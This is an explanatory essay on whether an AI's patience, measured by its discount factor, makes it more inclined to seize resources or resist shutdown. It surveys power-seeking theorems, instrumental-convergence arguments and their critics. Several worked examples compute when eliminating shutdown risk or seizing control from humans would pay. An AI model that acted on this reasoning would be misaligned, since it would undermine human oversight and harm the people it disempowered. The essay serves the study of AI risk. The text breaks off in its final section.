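# Does patience make an AI more or less inclined to seize resources?

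## What does it mean for an AI to be patient?

In economics and in the study of artificial agents, patience means giving later outcomes nearly the same weight as earlier ones of the same size. A patient agent would wait until next year for eleven units of something it values rather than take ten this year, while an impatient one would take the ten. Papers on AI often call such agents "far-sighted" and "myopic". In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, the system's designers must decide how much a delayed reward counts.

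A patient agent cares about the far future. If an AI's goal could absorb resources for millions of years, then who ends up controlling those resources matters a lot to a patient AI. More patience could therefore make an advanced AI more inclined to take control from the people who run it. It could also make the AI easier to live alongside, just as patient people are willing to wait their turn. The definition alone doesn't settle the question, and researchers have defended both answers.

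Both answers start from instrumental goals, such as money, which an agent seeks because they help it get something else it wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals, including survival, help with so many different final goals that agents with little else in common would tend to pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that builds on his thesis, concedes that the thesis gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it doesn't yet predict what any agent will do. Patience is one factor that could determine that size.

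On one view, patience makes seizing resources more attractive. The resources at stake are the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation or agent starting from Earth could ever reach and use. An agent that barely discounts the future counts most of this endowment at close to full value, so it gains more than an impatient agent would from lasting resources and from taking them early. It also gains more from ending interference, meaning anything other agents might do to reduce its future control, such as shutting it down or competing for resources. On this view, humans are a liability even to an AI that has nothing against them. Saklakov (2026) models this mathematically in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, where a far-sighted agent facing even a 1% chance of shutdown per step has a strong incentive to eliminate the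 threat.

On the opposing view, patience is a reason for restraint. A patient agent that tried to seize resources and failed would lose the long future that made seizing them tempting, and it would lose little by waiting. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a sufficiently patient superintelligence with no rivals would take only part of what humans produce, because taking everything would leave less to take later. In that model, the worst outcome for humanity occurs only if the machine is myopic and humans can neither punish it nor flee. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies directly to Saklakov that if an AI could gradually build an industrial base away from Earth, far-sightedness could give it more reason to cooperate with humans while it still depends on their factories.

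### Discount factors and effective horizons

The usual measure of an agent's patience is its discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies value for each period of delay. A reward of size r that arrives t periods from now is worth γᵗr today. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this model in 1937, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the standard treatment in reinforcement learning.

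An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 a year values a reward next year at 99% of the same reward now, and a reward about 69 years away at half. If it receives one unit of value every year forever, the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), or 100 units. The endless stream is worth the same as 100 years without discounting, so the agent's effective horizon is 100 years.

More than a third of the stream's value still lies beyond the effective horizon of 100 years, so the horizon is not a cutoff. The share beyond any year t is γᵗ, because the tail that starts at year t is the whole stream again, scaled down by that factor. By year 1,000 the share has fallen to about 0.004%, so the agent has almost no stake in what happens a thousand years from now, and even less in distant galaxies, which would take far longer to reach.

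By contrast, an agent that discounts by one part in a million a year has an effective horizon of a million years, and 99.9% of the stream's value lies beyond year 1,000.

| γ per year | Effective horizon | Share of value beyond year 100 | Share of value beyond year 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 0.003% | effectively none |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
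| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

When γ is close to 1, a small increase can greatly lengthen an agent's effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten. The length of a time step matters just as much, and formal papers often don't specify it. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about a human lifetime if a step is a year, but under two minutes if a step is a second.

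Some authors use "effective horizon" for a longer stretch. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of periods needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. For ordinary discounting, this is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the horizon is 459 periods rather than 100. The paper also allows for a hard stop, a fixed date after which the agent cares about nothing. An agent with a hard stop at year 1,000 would be indifferent to a catastrophe in year 1,001.

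### Four meanings of a long time horizon

People mean quite different things when they say an AI has a "long time horizon", and the arguments about seizing resources don't apply equally to all of them.

The sense of "patience" closest to everyday use is low pure time preference. Pure time preference means caring less about an outcome just because it is later, not because it is less likely to happen. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, identifies it with the discount rate on future utility and distinguishes this from the discount rate on consumption, which can also reflect other reasons to want something sooner. A society that expects to be richer in 2100 may give up little today for an extra unit of consumption then, without caring any less about the well-being of people alive at that time. Similarly, an AI with no pure time preference could be unwilling to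 wait ten years for a factory, because it could use the factory in the meantime.

A long horizon can also mean that the agent's goal is about distant outcomes. An AI whose only aim is to deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes has no use for the year 3000, whatever its discount factor. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes an "adequate temporal horizon" one of the conditions for an AI to rationally attempt a takeover. There has to be time for the takeover to succeed and then time to use the power for whatever the AI cares about. How long that takes depends on how quickly the AI could act, so the condition has no fixed number of years attached. It also falls well short of caring about the whole future of the reachable universe. The essay calls this a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that much longer concern when the case for building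 goal-directed AI supports only something like "make money over the next year". (Whether real systems would be patient is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

An agent's planning range is how many steps ahead it can work out the consequences of its actions. This is an ability, while the discount factor describes what the agent values. The two are easy to confuse because both are called far-sightedness.

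In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated agent a repeated choice between an immediate reward of 4 and a reward of 1,000 that it could reach only by passing up the small one for six steps in a row. The agent knew exactly how its environment worked, so mistaken beliefs couldn't explain its choices. They varied its discount factor, γ, which is higher when an agent gives more weight to later rewards. With γ at 0.4 or below, the agent took the small reward every time and collected 792 over 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, it waited for the large reward, a policy worth 33,000 over the same number of steps.

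But the researchers also set the search depth of the program that chose the agent's moves, independently of γ. They used ten steps for these runs and report that the program needs at least seven to find the large reward. An agent with γ near 1 and a search depth of five would have kept taking the reward of 4, and an observer who saw only its behaviour could easily have called it impatient. The experiment is a toy with one deterministic choice, so it is not evidence of how patient larger systems are, but it shows why short-sighted behaviour is poor evidence of short-sighted values.

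Finally, a long horizon can mean a long expected life. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, supposes that an advanced AI might be functionally immortal and so think little of waiting decades. A long life gives an agent the opportunity to wait, but it doesn't determine how much the agent cares about the future. An immortal agent could still care only about today, and a person with a year to live can care a great deal about their grandchildren.

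An AI's plans also depend on how long it will keep pursuing its present goal, which may be much less time than its hardware or even its software lasts. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a forum essay, points out that further training might change the goal, and that developers might drop the model because a better one has come along or because the board has fired the chief executive.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses "time horizon" in a different sense from any of these. It means the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task, and it has no bearing on what the model cares about.

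### How a risk of shutdown acts like discounting

Expected lifespan and pure time preference are different things, but they affect the weight an agent gives future rewards in the same mathematical way. Suppose that in each period there is a chance p that humans permanently shut the agent down, after which it collects nothing. This chance per period of losing the ability to pursue its goal is the agent's hazard. The probability that the agent is still running after t periods is (1−p)ᵗ, and its own discounting multiplies a reward at that point by γᵗ. The reward's combined weight is therefore [γ(1−p)]ᵗ, so the agent plans as though its discount factor were γ(1−p), which Saklakov calls the "effective per-step discount".

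Fedus and colleagues show that an ordinary discount factor, γ, can also represent a known, constant hazard, where γ is the probability of continuing for another step. The agent becomes myopic as the hazard grows and far-sighted as it vanishes, even though its values haven't changed.

Suppose one agent has no pure time preference but faces a 1% yearly risk of shutdown, and another faces no risk but discounts the future by 1% a year. They agree on how much weight each future year gets, so they will make the same choice whenever the options don't affect the risk. They choose differently only when an option would lower the risk, because the first agent can remove its entire discount by eliminating the risk, while the second has nothing to gain.

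In most reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the discount factor γ and the agent can't change it. But an agent's actions can affect its chance of survival, and therefore its effective patience. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training agents to respect safety constraints, writes the combined factor as γα, where α is the probability of continuing and depends on the agent's situation and action. The paper uses "survival" as a device for penalising violations, but the same algebra applies to actual survival.

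How much an agent would gain from eliminating the risk of shutdown depends heavily on how patient it already is. Saklakov's example uses γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, which gives a combined discount factor of 0.9801 and a stream worth 50.25 steps of reward. Without the risk, the stream would be worth 100 steps, about twice as much. For an agent with γ = 0.5, eliminating the same risk raises the value from 1.98 steps to 2, a gain of 1%. For one with γ = 0.999999, it raises the value from just under 100 steps to a million, because almost all of that agent's effective discounting came from the risk of shutdown.

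Those figures measure how much an AI would gain from complete safety. Saklakov's model assumes that confrontation (an attempt to remove human control) provides this, because it always succeeds and no other danger remains afterwards. But *Can the AI afford to wait?* lists risks that an AI probably couldn't remove, including ones that affect civilisation as a whole. Even a small remaining risk greatly shortens the effective horizon of a very patient agent. If a risk of 0.1% per step remains after the shutdown risk has gone, the agent with γ = 0.999999 has an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps instead of a million.

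The equivalence also holds only for value that stops accruing when the agent stops operating. Saklakov's agent earns reward for operating, so shutdown ends all of its future reward. An agent that wants forests to exist in a thousand years loses less, because trees it has already planted keep growing. Similarly, one commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* says that an AI that has argued publicly for its values may still have influence after its developers delete it. The hazard still matters for goals like these, since a running agent can usually do more than a deleted one, but multiplying by (1−p) for every future year overstates the loss.

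Constant risk is also a simplification, and relaxing it tends to make the agent give more weight to the distant future. Fedus and colleagues, drawing on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, consider an agent that doesn't know its hazard rate and spreads its beliefs over many possible rates, with low ones the most likely. If the average of those rates is k, the weight on a reward at time t falls as 1/(1+kt). This is called hyperbolic discounting, and the weight drops quickly at first and then flattens out, because the agent will mostly reach the distant future in cases where the hazard was low all along. With k at 1% a year, the weight on year 1,000 is about 9%. An agent that knew the rate was 1% would give the same year a weight of less than 0.005%.

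## Why would caring about the far future make resources more valuable?

An agent that gives nearly full weight to distant years has three reasons to value resources more. A resource that lasts keeps producing things the agent cares about. An agent that can wait to use its resources can reinvest them and end up with more. And control that nobody can take away serves the agent's goal for as long as it has that goal. A resource can offer one of these advantages without the others. For example, a machine may earn its owner plenty to reinvest but wear out in ten years, and a government can confiscate land that would have stayed fertile for millennia.

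### A lasting resource is worth more at the same price

In the conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and to protect and improve themselves. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning a system will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that more of them helps with almost any goal.

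His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that a system would rather have resources sooner, because it can then use them for longer and stop others from using them. He made a similar point about efficiency. A system has to put in the work of finding a better algorithm only once, but it benefits from the improvement for the rest of its lifetime.

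Patience matters whenever an agent weighs a one-off cost against a lasting benefit. Suppose a plot of land yields one unit of value a year, starting now, and costs 30 units. To an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 a year, the land is worth 10 units, so it won't buy. To an agent with γ = 0.99 it is worth 100, and the same price is a bargain. (If many patient buyers wanted the land, they would bid the price up towards 100. An agent that takes land by force pays in effort and risk instead, though patient owners would also spend more on defending it.)

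Patience adds much less to the value of something that wears out. The table shows what a resource is worth if it yields one unit now and its output falls by a fixed percentage each year.

| Output lost each year | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

The most patient of these agents values permanent land 100,000 times as highly as the least patient one does. It values a machine that loses 10% of its output a year less than twice as highly. A very patient AI would therefore have a much stronger interest in territory, matter and energy sources than an impatient one, but only a slightly stronger interest in this year's computer chips.

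Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, saw no reason to expect that a superintelligence without rivals would be content with modest resources, such as enough computing power to run its own mind and a virtual world. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. A superintelligence could use them to run faster and for longer, to create new lives or civilisations, or to build backups and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

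He also expected acquiring resources to take far less effort in the future. Once a superintelligence can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself, it needs only one successful probe to gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe, provided no other intelligent life is there. Even a slight benefit would then justify expansion. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to harvest distant matter, which it could use to compute better ways of running the planet and to defend it.

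Bostrom points out in a footnote that an impatient AI won't necessarily stop expanding. Discounting leads it to give almost no weight to resources it would gain millions of years from now, but it gives equally little weight to the resources it would use to launch a probe at that time.

An agent's decision to expand depends on the delay between using resources and getting more back. Suppose launching a probe uses one unit of resources, and the probe delivers its resources 50 years later. An agent with γ = 0.9 launches it only if it will deliver more than 194 units, while an agent with γ = 0.99 needs only 1.65. These thresholds are the same whether the launch is today or in 100 million years. An impatient AI could therefore keep expanding forever if each step brought in enough resources soon enough.

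Having a small goal is rarely enough to exempt an agent from Bostrom's argument. Even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as getting those resources didn't sacrifice anything it valued. An agent is more likely to be exempt if its goal ends before extra resources would help enough to justify acquiring them, or if its values rule out the means of acquiring them. The incentive can also disappear if the agent has no easy way to acquire or use resources, or if rivals have already claimed everything within reach.

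### Savers end up with most of the resources

An agent can also use what its resources produce to acquire more of them. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, describes a simple model in which some owners do this and others don't. He tracks the resources devoted to each value rather than those held by each person, because one person or organisation may serve several values at once. Owners invest everything they devote to values that mostly concern the future, but they spend some of what they devote to other values. The share of the world's resources devoted to those other values gradually falls, until the great majority is devoted to extremely patient values. The shares then stay fixed, perhaps until some of the patient owners stop being patient.

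For example, take two agents that each start with 100 units and earn a return of 5% a year. One saves the whole return, while the other spends half of it on its goal and saves the rest, so their holdings grow by 5% and 2.5% a year. After 50 years the saver holds 77% of their combined total. After 100 years it holds 92% (13,150 units to the spender's 1,181), and after 200 years it holds more than 99%.

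After a century, the spender is almost twelve times richer than when it started and has spent 1,081 units on its goal. But the saver can now devote 13,150 units to its own goal, nearly six times the total of what the spender has spent and still holds.

Whether an agent prefers to save depends on its discount factor, γ, and the return on saving. At a 5% annual return, a unit saved for a year becomes 1.05 units, which are worth 1.05γ today. If each unit helps the agent's goal equally, the agent gains by waiting whenever γ is above about 0.952. An agent with γ = 0.9 would spend everything immediately, and one with γ = 0.99 would save everything. If the 5% return lasted forever, the patient agent would face the same choice every year and never spend anything.

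An agent's resources probably can't grow exponentially forever because, as Bostrom notes, the speed of light limits how fast it can expand. At best, they would grow roughly with the cube of the time elapsed, like the volume of an expanding sphere. If an agent's resources grew that way and it had to use them all at a single moment, it would do best to wait about 3/(1−γ) years, which is 300 years for γ = 0.99 and three million years for γ = 0.999999.

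Christiano calls his own model "empirically untenable" for the world so far, and gives four reasons:

- People can't determine the values of the next generation, and their own values change during their lives.
- Most income goes to workers, so someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output from it.
- Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes.
- Owners die, and they struggle to find successors who share their values exactly.

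He thinks machine intelligence could reverse all four. Owners could build machines with the values they chose, and whoever owned 1% of the machines would also receive 1% of the income from labour. Machines might win enough political representation to prevent redistribution, and a machine manager could stay in charge indefinitely or hand over to an exact copy. Random losses wouldn't change much. If an economy grows by 2% a year and accidents destroy 1%, owners face a growth rate of about 1%.

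Christiano considers this outcome plausible but "very far from certain". The assumption about choosing values looks especially doubtful for an AI that humans are still training.

Christiano's model shows that patient agents could end up with most resources, but not that they would seize them, because nobody in the model takes anything by force. A patient AI might see saving as an alternative to seizing. At the rates in the example, a saver that began with 1% of all wealth would catch up with a spender that began with 99% after about 190 years. But compounding also makes an early seizure more valuable, since each unit taken today could grow to 131 units in a century.

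### Permanent control pays for as long as the goal lasts

Land that produces forever may not always serve the same owner's goal. If an owner loses a fixed share of its holdings each year to taxes, theft or successors with different values, this lowers the land's value to the owner in the same way as a constant risk of shutdown. Very patient agents again have the most to gain from preventing such losses.

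Resources can also provide security. The superintelligence Bostrom describes uses its surplus for backups and defences, so further resources are more valuable to it because they help protect what it already has. He argues that this could continue indefinitely, even if each added defence helped much less than the last, because further resources would also keep getting easier to acquire.

An AI's control can outlast the AI itself if its successors share its goal. Bostrom observes that software can copy itself and move between machines, so preserving its goals may matter more than preserving any particular system. An agent that survives with a different goal has lost control, as far as its original goal is concerned. Omohundro made this point about self-improvement, arguing that a change that subtly altered a system's goals could lead it to act badly, by its present standards, throughout its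 whole future. He expected such systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves, and a patient one would have more reason to do so.

### Why an indifferent agent would still strip a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model Omohundro's claim mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their universe has a fixed number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent can divide its resources among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action may change the region's state and determines which resources the agent gets back. Regions affect one another only through this shared pool of resources. The agent can always do nothing in a region, and it finishes by halting in every region.

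The agent's utility is U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), where each term depends on the final state of one region. The agent chooses the feasible sequence of actions that maximizes this sum. If the term for a region is the same whatever state it ends in, the agent is indifferent to that region, but this doesn't necessarily mean the agent will leave it alone.

But the region may contain a "cheap lunch", Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a plan that uses only resources the agent can spare, returns all of them and brings in something new. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. The plan takes nothing away from the agent's best strategy elsewhere, so adding it leaves that strategy just as good. At least one optimal strategy therefore extracts resources from the region.

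That proves only that the agent may do so. If the extracted resources also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts something from the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is bigger than the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can turn a 0 or a 1 into an X to gain one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others.

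If the AI gives one region no weight, and the other regions contain enough 0s to use the energy on, it burns every cell in that region or all but one. If it does care about the region, it burns cells or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 is left. Either way, the people living there presumably don't get the arrangement they wanted.

The agent in this model is in effect perfectly patient. Its utility depends only on the final state, so it doesn't matter how many steps it takes, and in the Bit Universe it can always take more. A deadline would protect much of the region, because the agent can burn at most one cell per region per step. With a limit of ten steps, it would burn at most ten cells in a region of a thousand.

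Discounting would also make the agent stop sooner. This model has no discount factor, though the later theorems on power-seeking include one. Suppose the final state's value were multiplied by γ for each step before the agent halted, and each extra step of stripping produced one more 1. An agent that had N of them would continue only while γ(N+1) exceeded N. With γ = 0.9 it would stop at nine 1s, and with γ = 0.99 it would stop at 99.

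The result fails if extraction uses more resources than it yields, if the extra resources are useless elsewhere, or if the agent cares enough about keeping the region as it is. Richer resources in space don't by themselves make it fail. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out, an agent could harvest both the asteroid belt and Earth, as long as each yielded at least as much as harvesting it used.

A square metre of land receives an estimated 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds an estimated 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning all that living matter would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, ignoring losses in collecting either. An agent concerned only with the next few days would get more energy from the living matter. For a patient agent, nearly all the energy is in the sunlight, so it would mainly want the land.

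An AI might get more resources from people by trade than by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade if it gained more that way. But they expect the assumption that trade gains more to be reasonable only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

### What the argument assumes

This reasoning holds only if additional resources keep helping the agent. Patience multiplies the value of what a resource adds each year, so if an agent has already met its goal completely and more resources would add nothing, no amount of patience makes them worth having.

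The agent must also be able to keep the resources it takes. Bostrom warns that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates his argument in ways nobody fully understands. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model other agents only as parts of the environment whose behaviour their agent can predict. Häggström (2019) examined challenges to what he calls Omohundro–Bostrom theory and judged them far from conclusive, but he considered the theory's predictions tentative.

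Finally, taking resources must cost little compared with the stream of value they will provide. Patience helps with some costs but not others. Suppose an AI gets one unit a year by cooperating, and could get ten a year by seizing control. An attempt has a one-off cost of C and succeeds with probability p, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. Seizing control is then the better choice if

10p/(1−γ) − C > 1/(1−γ), or equivalently 10p − 1 > C(1−γ).

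If C is 50 units, an AI with γ = 0.9 needs a better than 60% chance of success. With γ = 0.99 it needs better than 15%, and with γ = 0.999999 barely more than 10%. Greater patience can make C negligible, since C is incurred only once, but it can't bring the required chance below 10%. This is because patience raises the value of the stream the AI would lose by failing and the stream it hopes to win by the same factor.

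## Do the power-seeking theorems depend on patience?

Some of the theorems do depend on patience. Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave their agent no discount factor, so their model can't show how patience affects its behaviour. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) included one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and proved that in worlds with the right symmetry, keeping options open tends to be optimal however impatient the agent is. But their result about avoiding shutdown covers only agents that maximise their long-run average reward, and these are the most patient agents possible.

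### Counting goals in a small world

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a list of states, a list of actions, and the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Those chances depend only on the agent's current state and action, not on how it reached that state. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects as a reward at each step it spends there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted total of these rewards.

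In a slightly simplified version of the paper's main example, an agent stands in a hallway. It can shut down, go through the left doorway, or go through the right doorway, and it can't reverse any of these choices. The left room has one place where the agent can stay, and the right room has two. Shutdown is a state like any other, so an agent that shuts down collects the shutdown reward at every step from then on. A high reward for shutdown represents a goal that the agent serves best by being off.

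If we don't know the reward function, we can assign six different rewards to the six states that matter (shutdown, two doorways and three places to stay) in all 720 possible ways, then count how often each choice is optimal.

| How the agent values the future | Shut down | Go left | Go right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the next step counts (γ = 0) | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Only the long-run average counts | 180 | 180 | 360 |

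The myopic agent compares shutdown with the two doorways, and all three are equally likely to have the highest reward. The patient agent heads for the best of the four states where it can remain, two of which are in the right room. It ignores the doorways because it passes through them only once.

Extra options make a big difference only to the patient agent. If the right room had 98 places to stay, shutdown would be optimal for 1% of the orderings when only the long-run average counts, but still for a third of them when the agent is myopic.

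Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by this kind of shuffling. They take any reward function, permute its rewards among the states, and count the permutations for which each action is optimal. They say most reward functions favor an action only if, for every starting reward function, it is optimal for at least as many permutations as the alternative. They weight every permutation equally, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely in practice.

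### What holds at any discount factor

At every discount factor, going right is the best choice for at least as many reward functions as going left. Any reward function that favours left can be turned into one that favours right by swapping the rewards of the two doorways, and swapping the reward of the left room's resting place with that of one in the right room. The right room then offers everything the left room used to offer, plus an extra resting place. So each reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right. Discounting doesn't affect the argument, because both routes take the same number of steps.

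Turner and colleagues prove a similar result about power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To calculate a state's POWER, they take the best discounted total reward the agent could get from that state, subtract the reward for already being there, average over possible reward functions and multiply by (1−γ)/γ. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a place in the right room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

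Those figures are the same at every γ only because the multiplier turns a total into an average per step. Without it, the right room's advantage over shutdown is γ/(6(1−γ)), which is 1.5 units at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. Patience doesn't change which of these states gives the agent more power, but a more patient agent would accept a larger one-time loss of reward to be in the better one.

Patience can also make a loss of power matter less. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A pause with a guaranteed restart one step later would therefore reduce a patient agent's POWER very little, while permanent shutdown could reduce it a lot.

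A move that leads to more POWER can also be suboptimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, with γ = 1, one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

### Why avoiding shutdown needs more patience

The swapping argument fails for a comparison between a room and shutdown, because the agent must go through a doorway to reach a room but starts receiving shutdown's reward immediately. Suppose every state has a reward of 1 except for one state with 0. If the zero is on the left doorway or the left room's resting place, shutdown is optimal and going left isn't. The opposite is true only if the zero is on shutdown itself. So two placements of the zero favor shutdown and one favors going left, at any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

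To get around this, Turner and colleagues use average-optimal policies, which maximise average reward over an infinite future. Doorways then don't affect the average, so the argument only needs to swap shutdown with any other state where the agent could stay. If there are at least two such other states, most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to run into a ghost could avoid it and still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid dying, even though most of the reward functions counted have nothing to do with the game's score.

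An agent that discounts slightly will often make the same choice, but how patient it has to be depends on the rewards and how far away they are. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and the best alternative gives 1 per step after ten steps with no reward. The agent avoids shutdown only if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9895. If the alternative were 1,000 steps away, γ would have to be above about 0.9999. Turner and colleagues leave the general connection between average-optimal policies and γ just below 1 to future work.

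The theorems also don't prove that patient agents take resources from others. The paper conjectures, extrapolating from its results, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. But its model contains no other agents with goals of their own from whom resources could be taken. The paper says that it doesn't yet offer a formal understanding of whether, when or why seeking POWER would disempower others.

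### What changes for trained agents

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and a trained system may not pursue the reward it received in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for both facts. They assume that training gives the agent some goal, and consider every goal that would have made its behaviour in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

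The agent must then choose between shutting down and continuing, in a situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Shuffling the rewards of unvisited states produces other goals that fit the training equally well. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n+1) of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, where n is the number of reachable states that the agent could revisit often enough for the discounted visits to total more than one.

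The more patient the agent, the larger n can be. In a long corridor where the agent can stop for good after any number of steps, a stopping place k steps away provides γᵏ⁻¹/(1−γ) discounted visits. With γ = 0.5, only the nearest place provides more than one, so the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. The guarantee rises to 96% with γ = 0.9, where there are 22 such places, and to 99.8% with γ = 0.99, where there are 459.

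The result also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that no reward is negative. (If every state outside shutdown had a negative reward, a patient agent would have more reason to shut down than an impatient one, because it would give more weight to future rewards.) Finally, it assumes that the agent's goal is drawn at random from all the goals that fit its training. This assumption matters a lot, because it means that training has no influence on what the goal rewards in unfamiliar situations.

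Krakovna and Kramar also let the agent collect the shutdown reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it accumulate forever. Counting the reward once makes sense for an agent that can't benefit from anything after it is off. But if the agent cares what happens after it shuts down, this undercounts the value of shutting down, and the error grows as the agent becomes more patient.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

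The philosopher David Thorstad objects that none of this shows AI would disempower humanity. He argues this in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and, with some changes, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Arguments for existential risk depend on the claim that AI systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

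(His summaries of Turner and colleagues have most reward functions favouring either room over shutdown at every discount factor. The example with a single zero shows that this isn't right. His objections don't depend on it, and the error makes the theorem look stronger than it is.)

He objects that the theorems involve "premise shifting", meaning that they establish something other than what the argument for catastrophe needs. An agent that wants to stay on might manage it by being useful. Having POWER means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving whales. Greater patience only partly narrows this gap. It makes permanent shutdown a bigger loss, so an agent would accept a larger one-off loss to prevent it. But patience doesn't affect whether attacking people would prevent shutdown or provoke it, and the theorems don't measure what an agent would lose in a confrontation.

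Thorstad also questions the counting of states, by imagining replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to keep AI harmless. But the prediction could be wrong because the agent sees all of those states as much the same, and in that case counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

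Patience makes this problem worse. If Dreamland has 97 places to stay and the two rooms have three in total, a myopic agent goes to Dreamland under a third of the orderings, while an agent that maximises average reward goes there under 97% of them. A defender could reply that real goals mostly concern the outside world, so we should count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. That seems a fair answer to Dreamland, but it assumes something about what AI systems care about, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need so few assumptions.

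Thorstad also argues that the number of shuffled values favouring an action doesn't show how likely a real agent is to take it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more shufflings that favour crime, but doesn't make him any likelier to commit a crime. He expects training to shape an advanced AI's values in a similar way, even if imperfectly.

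More patience wouldn't make training more likely to produce bad values, but it could change what an AI with mixed values does. Suppose an AI would gain one unit a year from disempowering people, but counts the act itself as a loss of 1,000 units. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 a year, the gain is worth 100 units and the AI refrains. With γ = 0.9999, the gain is worth 10,000 units and the AI goes ahead. If the AI instead counts a loss of two units for every year that people lack control, the loss is always twice the gain, so the AI refrains however patient it is.

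### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument and imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires about how the whole world might go. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. But she leans towards plans that leave less to chance, keeping her present desires in many simple cases, and choices that lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general lean towards survival or resources.

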